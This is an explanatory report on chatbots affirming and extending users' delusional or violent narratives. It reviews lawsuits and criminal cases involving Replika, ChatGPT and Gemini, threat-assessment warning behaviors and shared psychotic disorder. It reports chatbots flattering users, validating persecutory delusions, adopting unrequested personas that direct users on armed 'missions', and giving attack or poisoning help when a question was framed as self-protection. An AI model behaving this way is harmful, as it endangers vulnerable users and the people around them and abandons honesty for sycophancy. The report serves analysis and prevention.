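# Detecting when a chatbot helps build a user's violent or delusional narrative

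## What does it mean for a chatbot to co-build a narrative, and what cases are known?

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which run on large language models, for practical tasks and also for company and advice, sometimes in conversations that last for weeks. In a small number of these conversations, the user brings a belief with no basis in fact, or a grievance that is turning violent, and the chatbot agrees, adds detail and suggests what to do next. Some of these users have later killed themselves or other people, and families have sued. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 suits against OpenAI by early September 2026 over harm to users or to people around them. More than 30 of those concern the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

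### How a reply comes about

A language model writes by continuing a text called its context, which contains the developer's instructions, the earlier messages of the conversation and, in many products, notes stored from past conversations. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the reply is complete. No step in this process marks statements in the context as true or false.

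When the user writes again, the chatbot's last reply is part of the context. If that reply treated a neighbor as a spy, the model is now continuing a text in which both parties agree that the neighbor is a spy.

Training can have the same effect. Developers tune their models partly on people's ratings of sample answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. According to an opinion piece in The New Republic, companies also have a commercial motive for sycophancy, because flattered users stay longer. The same piece reports that OpenAI partly rolled back sycophancy in ChatGPT in April 2025 after a public backlash, and that Anthropic announced large reductions in its chatbot Claude that December.

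The clinical terms "delusion" and "psychosis" recur in the cases. A delusion is a fixed belief that persists despite conflicting evidence and that the person's culture or group does not explain. Psychosis is the wider condition. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, an English criminal judgment, Hilliard (2023) describes it as a loss of contact with reality that is marked by delusions and hallucinations and can be brought on by stress and lack of sleep. Psychosis comes in degrees and can fluctuate, so a court or a doctor often cannot tell when it began.

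A chatbot co-builds a narrative when it affirms, elaborates or extends a user's delusional or violent story, so that the story becomes a joint product. This definition depends only on the text of the conversation. It applies regardless of who began the story or whether the chatbot's part in it changed what the user did, a question psychiatrists and lawyers dispute.

### Endorsement, justification and practical help

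A chatbot can contribute to a user's violent or delusional narrative by endorsing and extending a false belief, justifying a grievance, or supplying practical help. Endorsement is the hardest of these to tell apart from ordinary kindness, and an invented exchange illustrates the difference.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbor's porch light is flickering in code and that he has not slept for days. A sympathetic chatbot might reply, "That sounds frightening, and so little sleep would wear anyone down. I can't see a sign that the light is a message, and a loose bulb can flicker like that. Could someone come over and sit with you?" A chatbot that co-builds the narrative might reply, "You're right to trust your instincts. A rhythm that regular is rarely an accident, and the pauses could mean a second house is answering. Keep a log and we'll decode it together."

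Both replies are warm. The sympathetic one takes the fear seriously and gently doubts the claim about the light. The co-building one accepts the claim, then adds a second house, which the man had not thought of, and a task for them to do together. The next night he returns with a list of times and asks who lives in the second house. By then he takes the chatbot's invention as given, and it is also a premise in the chatbot's context.

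A chatbot can justify a user's grievance without stating anything false. A man may be right that his girlfriend left him and that his employer passed him over. The chatbot adds the judgments that he was wronged, that his rage is proportionate, and that they deserve whatever happens to them. A system that only compared the chatbot's statements with the facts would miss these judgments.

Practical help means information or planning that serves the act. A chatbot can give it without endorsing the act, because a user can hide the purpose of a question. Company rules address this kind of contribution most directly. The New Republic quotes OpenAI's pledge that its models refuse requests for "instructions, tactics or planning" that could enable violence. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also forbids encouraging delusions, but the company concedes in the same document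 that its production models do not yet fully follow it. The New Republic objects that a chatbot can reward a personal myth and nudge a vulnerable user toward violence even if the user never asks for help with an attack.

A threat assessor (a specialist who judges whether someone is moving toward targeted violence) described half a dozen recent cases to Mother Jones. The assessor said that chatbots' technical answers gave insecure people "a feeling of power", which was intoxicating and reinforcing. If that is right, even a dry answer to a practical question can strengthen the user's narrative.

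### Cases of an endorsed delusion

The evidence for the known cases varies in quality. A guilty plea establishes what the defendant did, but seldom what the chatbot contributed. Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, if they are complete. A civil complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which parts of the chats to quote.

The oldest case is also the best documented. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. About three weeks earlier, he had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one called Sarai. Chail pleaded guilty. The judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing, and his remarks summarize the messages between Chail and Sarai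 date by date.

The companion's replies sometimes encouraged Chail and sometimes discouraged him. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said it did not. On 22 December he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him. But on 11 December, when he wrote that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On 18 December it described itself as "a robot through and through", and the next day it insisted that their love was real. On Christmas Eve it told him that it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told police that he gave himself up because, in the castle grounds, he remembered being told that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that this memory led him to abandon the plan.

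The plan also did not begin with the app. Hilliard found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, which was in September at the earliest. Chail also bought the weapon before he joined Replika. The chatbot figured most directly in a different delusion, that he was in touch with an angel through the app and would join the angel after death.

The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but two who took opposite sides gave similar accounts of the chatbot's role. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought that loneliness and depression left him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, saw no psychosis but thought that the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. The New Republic presents Chail as a user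 who met "minimal resistance" from a chatbot that fueled his delusions. The judge's chronology supports a weaker claim, that the chatbot gave Chail a mix of reassurance and dissuasion when he already had a plan.

In October 2023 Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody and a further five years on licence. Under this hybrid order, he stays in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, until he has received the treatment he needs, and then moves to prison. The company behind Replika was not a party to the case, and the sentencing remarks include no response from it.

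In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg of Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, who was a subject of his delusions, and himself. A wrongful death suit against OpenAI and Microsoft followed in December (Fortune, 2025). According to the complaint, ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's fears that the household printer and his mother were spying on him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him. It also allegedly told him that he had "awakened" it into consciousness and that his enemies were targeting him for his divine powers. The complaint quotes ChatGPT as writing of these enemies, "They're terrified of what happens if you succeed."

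If the quotations are accurate, the chatbot endorsed Soelberg's existing belief that he was being persecuted and extended it by adding a motive. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. They are relevant to the claim that ChatGPT fed a delusion about his mother, but they don't directly support a claim that it urged him to kill her. Because Soelberg is dead, no criminal trial will examine the evidence, and the civil claims remain allegations. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's general position is that its product does not cause such harm and that the company keeps improving its safeguards.

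The suit over Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, goes further, because his family alleges that the chatbot started the story. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) describes the complaint. Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as writing. After he switched to its voice mode, the family says, Gemini adopted a persona he had never requested, called him its husband and king, and spoke as if it were influencing events in the real world. By late September he was allegedly following its commands on missions to "liberate" it. One mission sent him, armed, to a storage area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck, with instructions to leave no witnesses, but no truck came. He killed himself on 2 October. According to the complaint, Gemini had presented death as a way to join it.

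Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Fortune (2026) that "AI is sending people on real-world missions which risk mass casualty events." Google replied that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The New Republic notes that Google also described the conversations as part of a long role-play. The company conceded that its models are not perfect.

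The role-play argument is central here. A user who asks for a thriller should get one, and a page of a thriller can look just like a page of shared delusion. The difference is whether the user takes the text for fiction. The family answers that Gavalas had not asked for the character and that he drove to the airport. So far the public has only the complaint's version of the messages. The family filed the complaint in federal court in California on 4 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026) records that as of April Google had filed neither an answer nor a motion, and that the first case conference was set for June.

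### Cases of a justified grievance

A man in Pittsburgh pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. According to Mother Jones, court documents describe how he relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. His plea establishes the stalking and the threats, but not how much the chatbot's answers influenced him. Without the messages, an outsider cannot tell whether ChatGPT actively encouraged him or blandly agreed with him and he chose to read that as support. Mother Jones reports no comment from OpenAI on this case beyond the company's general denial that its product causes harm.

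A civil suit filed in California in April 2026 describes a similar pattern in more detail. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes the complaint, in which an anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions about her. He then allegedly used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to produce false reports in a clinical style that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. This account rests entirely on the complaint, but if it is accurate, the chatbot both encouraged his delusions and helped make them look like expert findings that other people could believe.

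### Cases of practical help

In other cases the evidence concerns assistance with an attack, and the public record contains little or nothing about a shared story.

In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas after consulting ChatGPT while preparing. In a response quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

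Three months later a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. WCTV, a television station in Tallahassee, obtained the ChatGPT history of the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, from a state's attorney's office. According to Mother Jones's account of WCTV's analysis, the history includes suicidal thoughts, questions about what happens in court to school shooters, and practical questions about the attack. About three minutes before the shooting began, ChatGPT answered the last of the practical questions and offered to tailor its answer further. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors also say the chatbot advised Ikner on the attack. Ikner was still the alleged shooter when these accounts appeared in April and May 2026.

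OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It says that it identified an account probably belonging to the suspect after it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, and that it passed the information to police on its own initiative. The shooting has since produced several proceedings:

- Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026. By mid-October she had told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.
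- OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* gives its grounds: it could not have known what the shooter planned, and it had no duty to warn.
- Madison Askins brought another suit in federal court in Tallahassee. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

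Uthmeier, who had opened an investigation of OpenAI partly because of the shooting, has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in state court on 1 June, is a broader consumer-protection case. In mid-September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had returned the case to state court.

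The chatbot's alleged role in the Finnish case resembles its role in the Florida one, but the Finnish case unfolded more slowly. In May 2025 a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. Mother Jones, citing a CNN report on court documents, says he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare and had made hundreds of queries, some about earlier mass killings. Mother Jones does not report an outcome for the prosecution, and OpenAI had not commented publicly on the case as of April 2026.

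### A complaint that alleges all three

In the newest case, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 5 November 2026. The Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him* gives the fullest account. According to the complaint, Gates's wife routinely used ChatGPT for work and household questions before she turned to it about her marriage. ChatGPT then allegedly became an "echo chamber and amplifier" for her belief that he was spying on her and meant to leave her and her children with nothing. If so, ChatGPT both endorsed a false belief and justified a grievance.

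ChatGPT then allegedly gave practical help. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarizes the claim as a "personalized plan" to kill Gates and escape punishment. Gates's lawyers filed screenshots in which his wife reportedly presented questions about poison as self-protection, saying he might poison her. ChatGPT replied to one that it was "a critical question" and that she was asking "for exactly the right reason." If the screenshots are genuine, the reply shows how one contribution to a narrative can lead to another. ChatGPT had accepted the story that her husband was a threat, so it treated a question about poisoning as a frightened woman's precaution.

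Police charged Gates's wife in 2025 with attempted murder and food contamination, but prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, so no criminal court has found that she tried to kill him. The suit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the case the tenth homicide in less than two years that ChatGPT is accused of abetting, but Gates is alive, so it is not a homicide. OpenAI says it has banned the user and given information to the police. According to the Daily Pioneer, chatbot makers in other pending cases have argued that chatbot output is protected speech and isn't covered by product liability law, and have denied direct responsibility for users' crimes.

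## What do threat assessors look for before an attack?

Threat assessors deal with targeted violence, which a person plans and directs at a chosen person, group or place, rather than violence that comes from a sudden loss of temper. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy writes in *Extremism, Terrorism, and Mental Disorder* (2026) that targeted violence usually begins with a grievance, a mixture of loss, humiliation, anger and blame. The person comes to see violence as the only remedy, decides to use it, chooses a target, prepares and acts. This tends to take weeks or months. The person often grows calmer as the plan becomes firm, so an assessor who looks only for rage can miss the danger.

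The time an attacker spends planning gives others a chance to prevent the attack. In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, written for the FBI, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) examined police files on 63 people who carried out public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Of the 34 shooters whose planning they could date, 26 had planned for a week or longer. But assessors can use that time only if the attacker shows warning signs, and some show none.

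### Posing a threat and making one

Threat assessors ask whether a person poses a threat, which means that the person's conduct shows they are moving toward an attack. Assessors look at conduct because many attackers never make a threat, meaning they never say or write that they will do harm. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) cites two studies of attacks on public figures in the United States and Europe. None of the 58 attackers had directly threatened the target or the police beforehand.

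A direct threat still deserves attention, particularly between people who are close. Meloy and O'Toole describe an "intimacy effect," in which a threat predicts violence better the closer the relationship is. In the FBI's sample, 22 of the 40 shooters with an identifiable target had threatened or confronted that target, almost always in person. Silver and colleagues count intimidating confrontations as threats, which partly explains the higher figure. They suggest that few shooters threaten in writing because a written threat brings police and extra security, which someone planning an attack wants to avoid.

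Assessors use structured professional judgment to decide whether a person poses a threat. A published instrument lists and defines factors that research has linked to violence. The assessor checks the evidence for each factor, then uses their own judgment to weigh the whole case and give an opinion on the likely target and on how probable, severe and imminent an attack is. Meloy and O'Toole consider this method much more reliable than an expert's unaided impression.

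### The eight warning behaviors

Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) proposed eight warning behaviors, which are recent, changing patterns of conduct that suggest a rising risk of targeted violence. A criminal record may also raise a person's risk, but it does not change from week to week, so it cannot show that an attack is getting closer.

The definitions below follow Meloy's current wording. The examples concern an invented man who blames a former manager for the loss of his job.

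| Warning behavior | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning, preparation or implementation of an attack | He starts to study the manager's daily routine. |
| Fixation | An increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or a cause, while social and working life deteriorates | He talks only about the manager, stops looking for work and loses his friends. |
| Identification | A wish to be a warrior, a close association with weapons or military gear, or identification with earlier attackers or as the agent of a cause | He begins to call himself a soldier for mistreated workers. |
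| Novel aggression | A first act of violence that seems unrelated to the planned attack | He has never been in a fight, and he hits a stranger. |
| Energy burst | An increase in the frequency or variety of activities related to the target, usually in the hours, days or weeks before | After months indoors, he is out every day on errands that concern the company. |
| Leakage | Communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target | He tells his sister that the manager will not live to see the new year. |
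| Last resort | Evidence that the person feels compelled to act violently, often at once | He pays his debts, gives away his cat and says he has no other way out. |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police before the attack | He writes to the manager that he will kill her. |

A training summary from Virginia's Department of Criminal Justice Services says the activities in an energy burst can be fairly harmless on their own. It also says losing a partner or a job often triggers last-resort behavior.

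Meloy writes that targeted attackers show five of the eight warning behaviors on average. He lists pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort as possible signs that an attack is near. Identification can grow out of fixation, when someone who thinks about a cause all the time comes to see himself as its fighter. Meloy's example is someone who posts admiring comments about the Islamic State and one day posts a picture of himself with the words "I'm a soldier for ISIS." *The Concept of Identification in Threat Assessment* (Meloy, Mohandie and colleagues, 2015) also counts the wish to imitate earlier attackers, and often to outdo them, as identification.

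Slightly under half of attackers show an energy burst, a rise in offline activity that usually comes with a drop in online activity. Suddenly going silent online can therefore be a warning sign.

### Leakage

O'Toole introduced the term "leakage" in 2000, in an FBI study of school violence. She used it broadly, for any clue to feelings, fantasies or intentions that might signal a violent act. In 2011 Meloy and O'Toole narrowed it to communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target. Under this definition, a poem about despair is leakage only if it also expresses an intent to hurt someone. The communication can take the form of speech, a letter, a diary, a blog, a video or a medium "yet to be invented". Meloy and O'Toole also require that an assessor could have discovered it before the act.

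People leak their intentions for many reasons, including excitement, a sense of power, a wish to frighten or attract attention, and anxiety about the coming act, according to Meloy and O'Toole. A man who attacked a fitness class near Pittsburgh in 2009 had blogged about his intention for months, and Meloy and O'Toole interpret his posts as a bid for attention and for a memorial after his death. They reject the common idea that attackers leak because they want to be stopped.

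In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues studied 170 mass shooters and found that leakage, or communicating intent to do harm beforehand, was associated with suicidality and with having received counseling. They suggest that leakage may be best understood as a cry for help. But the link with counseling may also arise because people in counseling have someone to tell and the counselor may keep a record.

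Estimates of the share of attackers who leak their intent range from about half to more than four-fifths. The highest estimate comes from a study of mass public shootings, reported in the Kiowa County Press article *Most mass shooters show warning signs before attacks, study finds*.

| Sample | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 US active shooters, 2000–2013 | Clues to violent intent, including hints and boasts | 56% (7 of 8 minors, 28 of 55 adults) | Silver and colleagues |
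| 30 adult mass murderers | Specific or general threats to third parties | 67% | Meloy and O’Toole |
| 34 adolescent mass murderers | Threatening statements about the killing, usually to third parties | 58% | Meloy and O’Toole |
| 37 US school shooting cases | At least one other person knew of the idea or plan | 81% | Meloy and O’Toole |
| 170 US mass public shooters | Communication of an intent to do harm | Nearly half | Peterson and colleagues |
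| 171 US mass public shootings, 1999–2024 | Violent thoughts or intentions communicated to at least one person | Nearly 86% | Kiowa County Press |

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things as leakage. Those who include violent thoughts will find more of it than those who require intent. Specific plans are rarer still. Peterson and colleagues found them in 44.3% of the shooters who leaked, or about a fifth of the whole sample. Age may matter too, though the FBI's figure for minors is based on only eight people.

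Leakage can prevent an attack only if the listener takes it seriously and acts. In the FBI's sample, no bystander reported leakage to the police, although in 41% of cases someone had reported some concerning behavior. Meloy and O'Toole describe how listeners explain a remark away. Before a 2008 school shooting in Finland, the attacker told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting, and she thought he was joking.

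Professionals can make the same mistake. Five months before the shootings at the University of Texas in 1966, Charles Whitman told a university psychiatrist about a fantasy of shooting people from the campus tower. The psychiatrist later explained that other students often made similar references to violence. He may well have been right about the other students. The main difficulty with leakage as a signal is that many people say violent things and few act on them, whereas the samples in the table contain only people who acted. Meloy and O'Toole therefore advise assessors never to judge a single remark alone, and to look for further leakage and other warning behaviors.

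### Fixation

Meloy and O'Toole, citing a 2009 paper, describe fixation as an increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or a cause. The definition comes from Paul Mullen and colleagues at the Fixated Research Project, who studied people who pursue politicians and the British royal family. Meloy adds that the person's social and working life deteriorates. This distinguishes fixation from ordinary devotion, since a campaigner can think about a cause all day and still keep a job and friends. Meloy reports that 80% of targeted attackers show a fixation in the months or years before the attack, but he notes that fixations are very common and do not predict an attack by themselves.

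Meloy and Rahman (2021), in *Cognitive-affective drivers of fixation in threat assessment*, distinguish three mental states that can drive a fixation:

- An obsession is a recurring, unwanted thought that the person usually tries to resist.
- A delusion is a fixed belief that the person's culture or group does not explain.
- An extreme overvalued belief is one that other members of the person's culture, religion or subculture share, and that the person relishes, amplifies and defends.

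*Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* (Rahman, Hartz and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a belief grows more dominant, more refined and more resistant to challenge. The person becomes intensely committed to it and may turn violent for it. Meloy's example is the man who killed nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. He did not invent his extreme white supremacist beliefs, and many others shared them. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs and Targeted Violence* (2024) calls this kind of belief the most common driver of pathological fixation. But the belief alone does not explain the violence, and Kristinsdottir et al. (2025) ask why some people who hold such beliefs are willing to act violently.

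The driver affects what a clinician can do. Doctors can often treat obsessions and delusions. But Meloy writes that no medical treatment currently exists for an extreme overvalued belief, so a psychiatrist has to rely more on the patient's family and social contacts.

Delusional people can also plan carefully. According to Meloy, a delusion may even give a person resolve that doubt and anxiety would otherwise weaken. He also describes how a delusion can draw on a subculture. In his example, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia who has delusions about his body finds online material about lizard people and concludes that they are causing his symptoms, which gives him an enemy to act against.

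### How well the warning behaviors predict violence

Much of the research on warning behaviors starts with people who attacked. *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) instead compared threateners who became violent with those who did not. The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All said they had made an explicit threat of violence between 2015 and 2020. The researchers excluded anyone who had made the threat in the same situation as a violent act.

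Participants answered one yes-or-no question about each warning behavior and reported whether they had later committed or attempted physical violence. The researchers dropped 88 people who gave inconsistent answers to a repeated question, which left 257. Of these, 133 reported violence after the threat and 124 did not.

The violent participants reported 5.3 warning behaviors on average and the others 2.1, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. Apart from direct threats, each behavior appeared in 61% to 68% of the violent group. In the nonviolent group, 31% reported fixation and between 14% and 19% reported each of the other six. For leakage, the figures were 61% and 14%. (The published table shows lower percentages because it divides most counts by the whole sample. It also prints 2.31 as the effect size for the total, but that is the pooled standard deviation.)

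The rate of direct threats differed little between the groups, at 83% and 73%, partly because everyone in the study had made some kind of threat. The phi coefficient measures the correlation between two yes-or-no answers, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.12 for direct threats and ranged from 0.36 for fixation to 0.50 for pathway behavior.

People who reported one behavior tended to report others, so Almond and colleagues also tested whether each one improved a prediction that already used the rest. Pathway behavior, energy burst and novel aggression did, and each multiplied the odds of violence by about three to four. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals ranging from 1.3 at the lowest to 8.3 at the highest. Leakage and fixation did not improve the prediction by a statistically reliable amount. Leakage can still be useful in practice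 because it may be the first sign another person notices, which gives them a reason to look for the other behaviors.

The wording of the questions may have made two of the three strongest predictors look stronger. The novel aggression question covered earlier violent acts, and the energy burst question partly covered an increase in violent behavior. A person with a recent run of violence could answer yes to both and then report further violence.

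The study has other limits. Participants were recalling the period before the threat, and someone who knows they became violent may remember the lead-up as more deliberate than it was. All the answers came from one survey, so a participant who tended to answer yes would strengthen every association. The researchers counted everything from pushing and spitting to homicide as violence. About half the sample became violent, so the proportion was very high among those who leaked, with 81 of 98 becoming violent. That proportion would be far lower in a population where violence is rare.

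Samples of known attackers cannot show how many people behave in the same way and never attack anyone. They also leave out people who were stopped before they could attack. Investigators search an attacker's past already knowing the outcome, so an old remark can take on a meaning it did not have at the time. Silver and colleagues warn readers not to use their findings as a checklist or to treat the behaviors as predictive.

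Studies with a comparison group have produced mixed results on leakage. Almond and colleagues review some research that found attackers and nonviolent people leaked about equally often, and two studies of extremists that linked leakage to violence. A better test would record the behaviors first and then follow people over time, but Almond and colleagues note a lack of such studies.

### The TRAP-18

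Meloy included the eight warning behaviors in the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), an instrument for assessing lone-actor terrorists. Its other ten items are "distal characteristics", which usually develop over a longer time, such as a personal grievance or a mental disorder. The assessor codes all 18 items and decides whether the case needs active management or only monitoring. Almond and colleagues repeat a point from earlier research on the instrument, that even one warning behavior suggests the threat is close.

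Meloy reports excellent agreement between TRAP-18 coders and says the instrument is valid in several senses, including "postdictive" validity, meaning it fits cases whose outcome the researchers already know. He discloses that he earns income from TRAP-18 training and licenses, so other researchers' assessments are especially useful. Almond and colleagues conclude that the instrument as a whole appears to distinguish people who carried out terrorist violence from those who did not, but that only a few of its eight warning behaviors have consistently predicted such violence. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) also tried ChatGPT-4o as a TRAP-18 coder in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*.

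Assessors can draw on interviews, official records and people who know the subject. A chat log alone would probably leave several of the 18 items blank.

### Does confiding in a chatbot count as leakage?

Before he went to Windsor Castle, Jaswant Singh Chail asked his Replika companion about going after his target earlier than planned. It is unclear whether that message counts as leakage if no person could have seen it in time.

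A message to a chatbot can count as leakage under Meloy and O'Toole's definition, even though a chatbot is not a person, if someone could have discovered the message before the act. The definition includes diaries, such as the one in which Sirhan Sirhan wrote repeatedly in 1968 that Robert Kennedy must die, and it allows for media that did not yet exist. A company that stores and scans conversations could discover such a message. If the model runs on the user's own computer and sends nothing out, the message is harder for anyone else to discover, like a diary in a locked drawer.

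Almond and colleagues' survey asked participants whether they had told "anyone" of their intent or posted it in a public place. Someone who had confided only in a chatbot could honestly answer no.

Even if such messages count as leakage, the rates in the table may not apply to them. The people in those samples mostly revealed their intent to other people, some to frighten or impress them. A user may confide in a chatbot because no one else will know. The studies cannot show how often such users go on to attack.

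Some of what users type is better described as a warning behavior other than leakage. A practical question about an attack is research, which is a pathway behavior. It is leakage only if it also reveals an intent to harm someone. In the Finnish stabbing case, the boy's queries about earlier mass killings could have been research or a sign that he identified with the killers, and the queries alone would not show which.

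Mother Jones argues that chatbots widen the scope of leakage because users reveal violent thoughts and plans over long conversations. A classmate or stranger can notice and report a worrying social media post, but usually only the company can see a chat. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, a summary of a policy report, private signs of planning may appear in a chat before the user has made a public threat, before the police know of any risk and even before the conduct is clearly illegal.

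The company is then in a similar position to the half-sister in Finland or the psychiatrist in Texas, but it often knows nothing about the user's life outside the chat. Unlike a diary, its chatbot replies at once, and the reply may encourage or discourage the user.

### What does "facilitated fixation" add?

Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that "what's happening is facilitated fixation." She was describing vulnerable people who look for credibility and validation and can now use a chatbot to put together a plan of action within minutes.

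Her description covers two of the eight warning behaviors. Validation feeds a preoccupation, which threat assessors call fixation, and help with a plan moves a person along the pathway to an attack. Either can happen without the other. The Soelberg complaint centers on validation, while the Florida State University chats center on practical answers.

The eight warning behaviors describe the conduct of one person. Ringrose's phrase adds a possible outside cause, replies that keep the person's preoccupation going. Such encouragement predates chatbots. Meloy writes that online communities with no opposing opinions can accelerate extreme overvalued beliefs. But a chatbot can encourage a user without any community, by elaborating a grievance that nobody else shares and fitting it to details the user has supplied. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that chatbots mirror these details back and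 "can be really good at the care and feeding of a delusion."

Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports similar concerns from ISD, a research organization that studies extremism. ISD calls this kind of private chat a "closed loop" because it has little of the friction or correction that people meet in social settings.

A belief that grows in this way is hard to place among Meloy and Rahman's three drivers. If only the user and the chatbot express it, no group shares it, so it is not an extreme overvalued belief, even if the user relishes and refines it. If it is fixed and false, it is closer to a delusion, although the chatbot constantly agrees with the user. In Meloy's lizard-people example, a subculture supplied the explanation for the patient's delusions, but a chatbot could invent an explanation for him alone.

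The evidence for facilitated fixation comes mostly from practitioners' accounts of confidential cases. Mother Jones (2026) later reported that threat assessors had seen chatbots' flattery and tactical advice fuel users' delusions and accelerate their planning, in cases where someone intervened before any violence. These accounts are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show what the same people would have done without a chatbot. A researcher could test the idea by establishing when the fixation and the chatbot use each began, and whether the person's work and social life got worse afterward. Chat logs would help with the dates, but evidence of decline would often have to come from people who know the user.

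## Is this a form of shared psychotic disorder?

When a user develops a belief with a chatbot, both keep repeating it, even if no subculture shares it. Psychiatrists have studied delusions shared by two people since the nineteenth century, under the names folie à deux ("madness for two") and shared psychotic disorder. Chatbot cases do not meet the criteria for that diagnosis, because a chatbot has no mental illness to pass on. Several psychiatrists draw the comparison anyway, because the older cases show how two parties in close contact can build a false belief together.

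### The history of the diagnosis

Jules Baillarger first reported the condition in 1860, according to StatPearls, a medical reference work. Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret gave it the name folie à deux in 1877 and set out three conditions, which Bhutani and Huremovic (2021), in *Folie a Deux*, summarize:

- One person is more active and intelligent, and imposes the delusion on a more passive partner.
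- The two live closely together, without outside influence.
- The delusion is fairly plausible and draws on common experiences, hopes and anxieties.

The passive partner also helps shape the delusion. According to a translation of the original conditions for the disorder, reproduced on the blog Neurocritic (2018), this partner resists at first and gradually gives in, while prompting the other to correct and modify the story. Eventually, both tell it in almost the same words.

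In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and described four subtypes. The person who passes on the delusion is usually called the "inducer", and the person who takes it up is called the "recipient".

- In imposed psychosis, a psychotic inducer passes a delusion to a recipient who is not psychotic. The recipient soon gives it up when the two are apart.
- In communicated psychosis, the recipient accepts the delusion only after long resistance, but then keeps it even after separation.
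- In simultaneous psychosis, two people who share risk factors develop the delusion at the same time.
- In induced psychosis, someone who already has delusions takes on new ones from another psychotic person.

The American Psychiatric Association listed the condition as shared paranoid disorder in the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III, and renamed it shared psychotic disorder in DSM-IV. The case report *Folie À Trois* sets out the DSM-IV criteria, which required a close relationship with someone who already had a similar delusion. The criteria also excluded cases better explained by a drug, a medical condition or another psychiatric disorder.

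DSM-5 (2013) dropped shared psychotic disorder as a separate diagnosis, though a clinician can still record "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder" within a broader category of other psychotic disorders. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 listed "induced delusional disorder", but *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) points out that ICD-11 has no standalone category for it.

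### What case reviews found about illness, separation and violence

*The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) compares 42 published cases from 1993 to 2005 with 61 cases from 1942 to 1993 that Silveira and Seeman had reviewed. All but one of the newer pairs were relatives or couples. Social isolation was present in 64% of the newer cases and 84% of the older ones.

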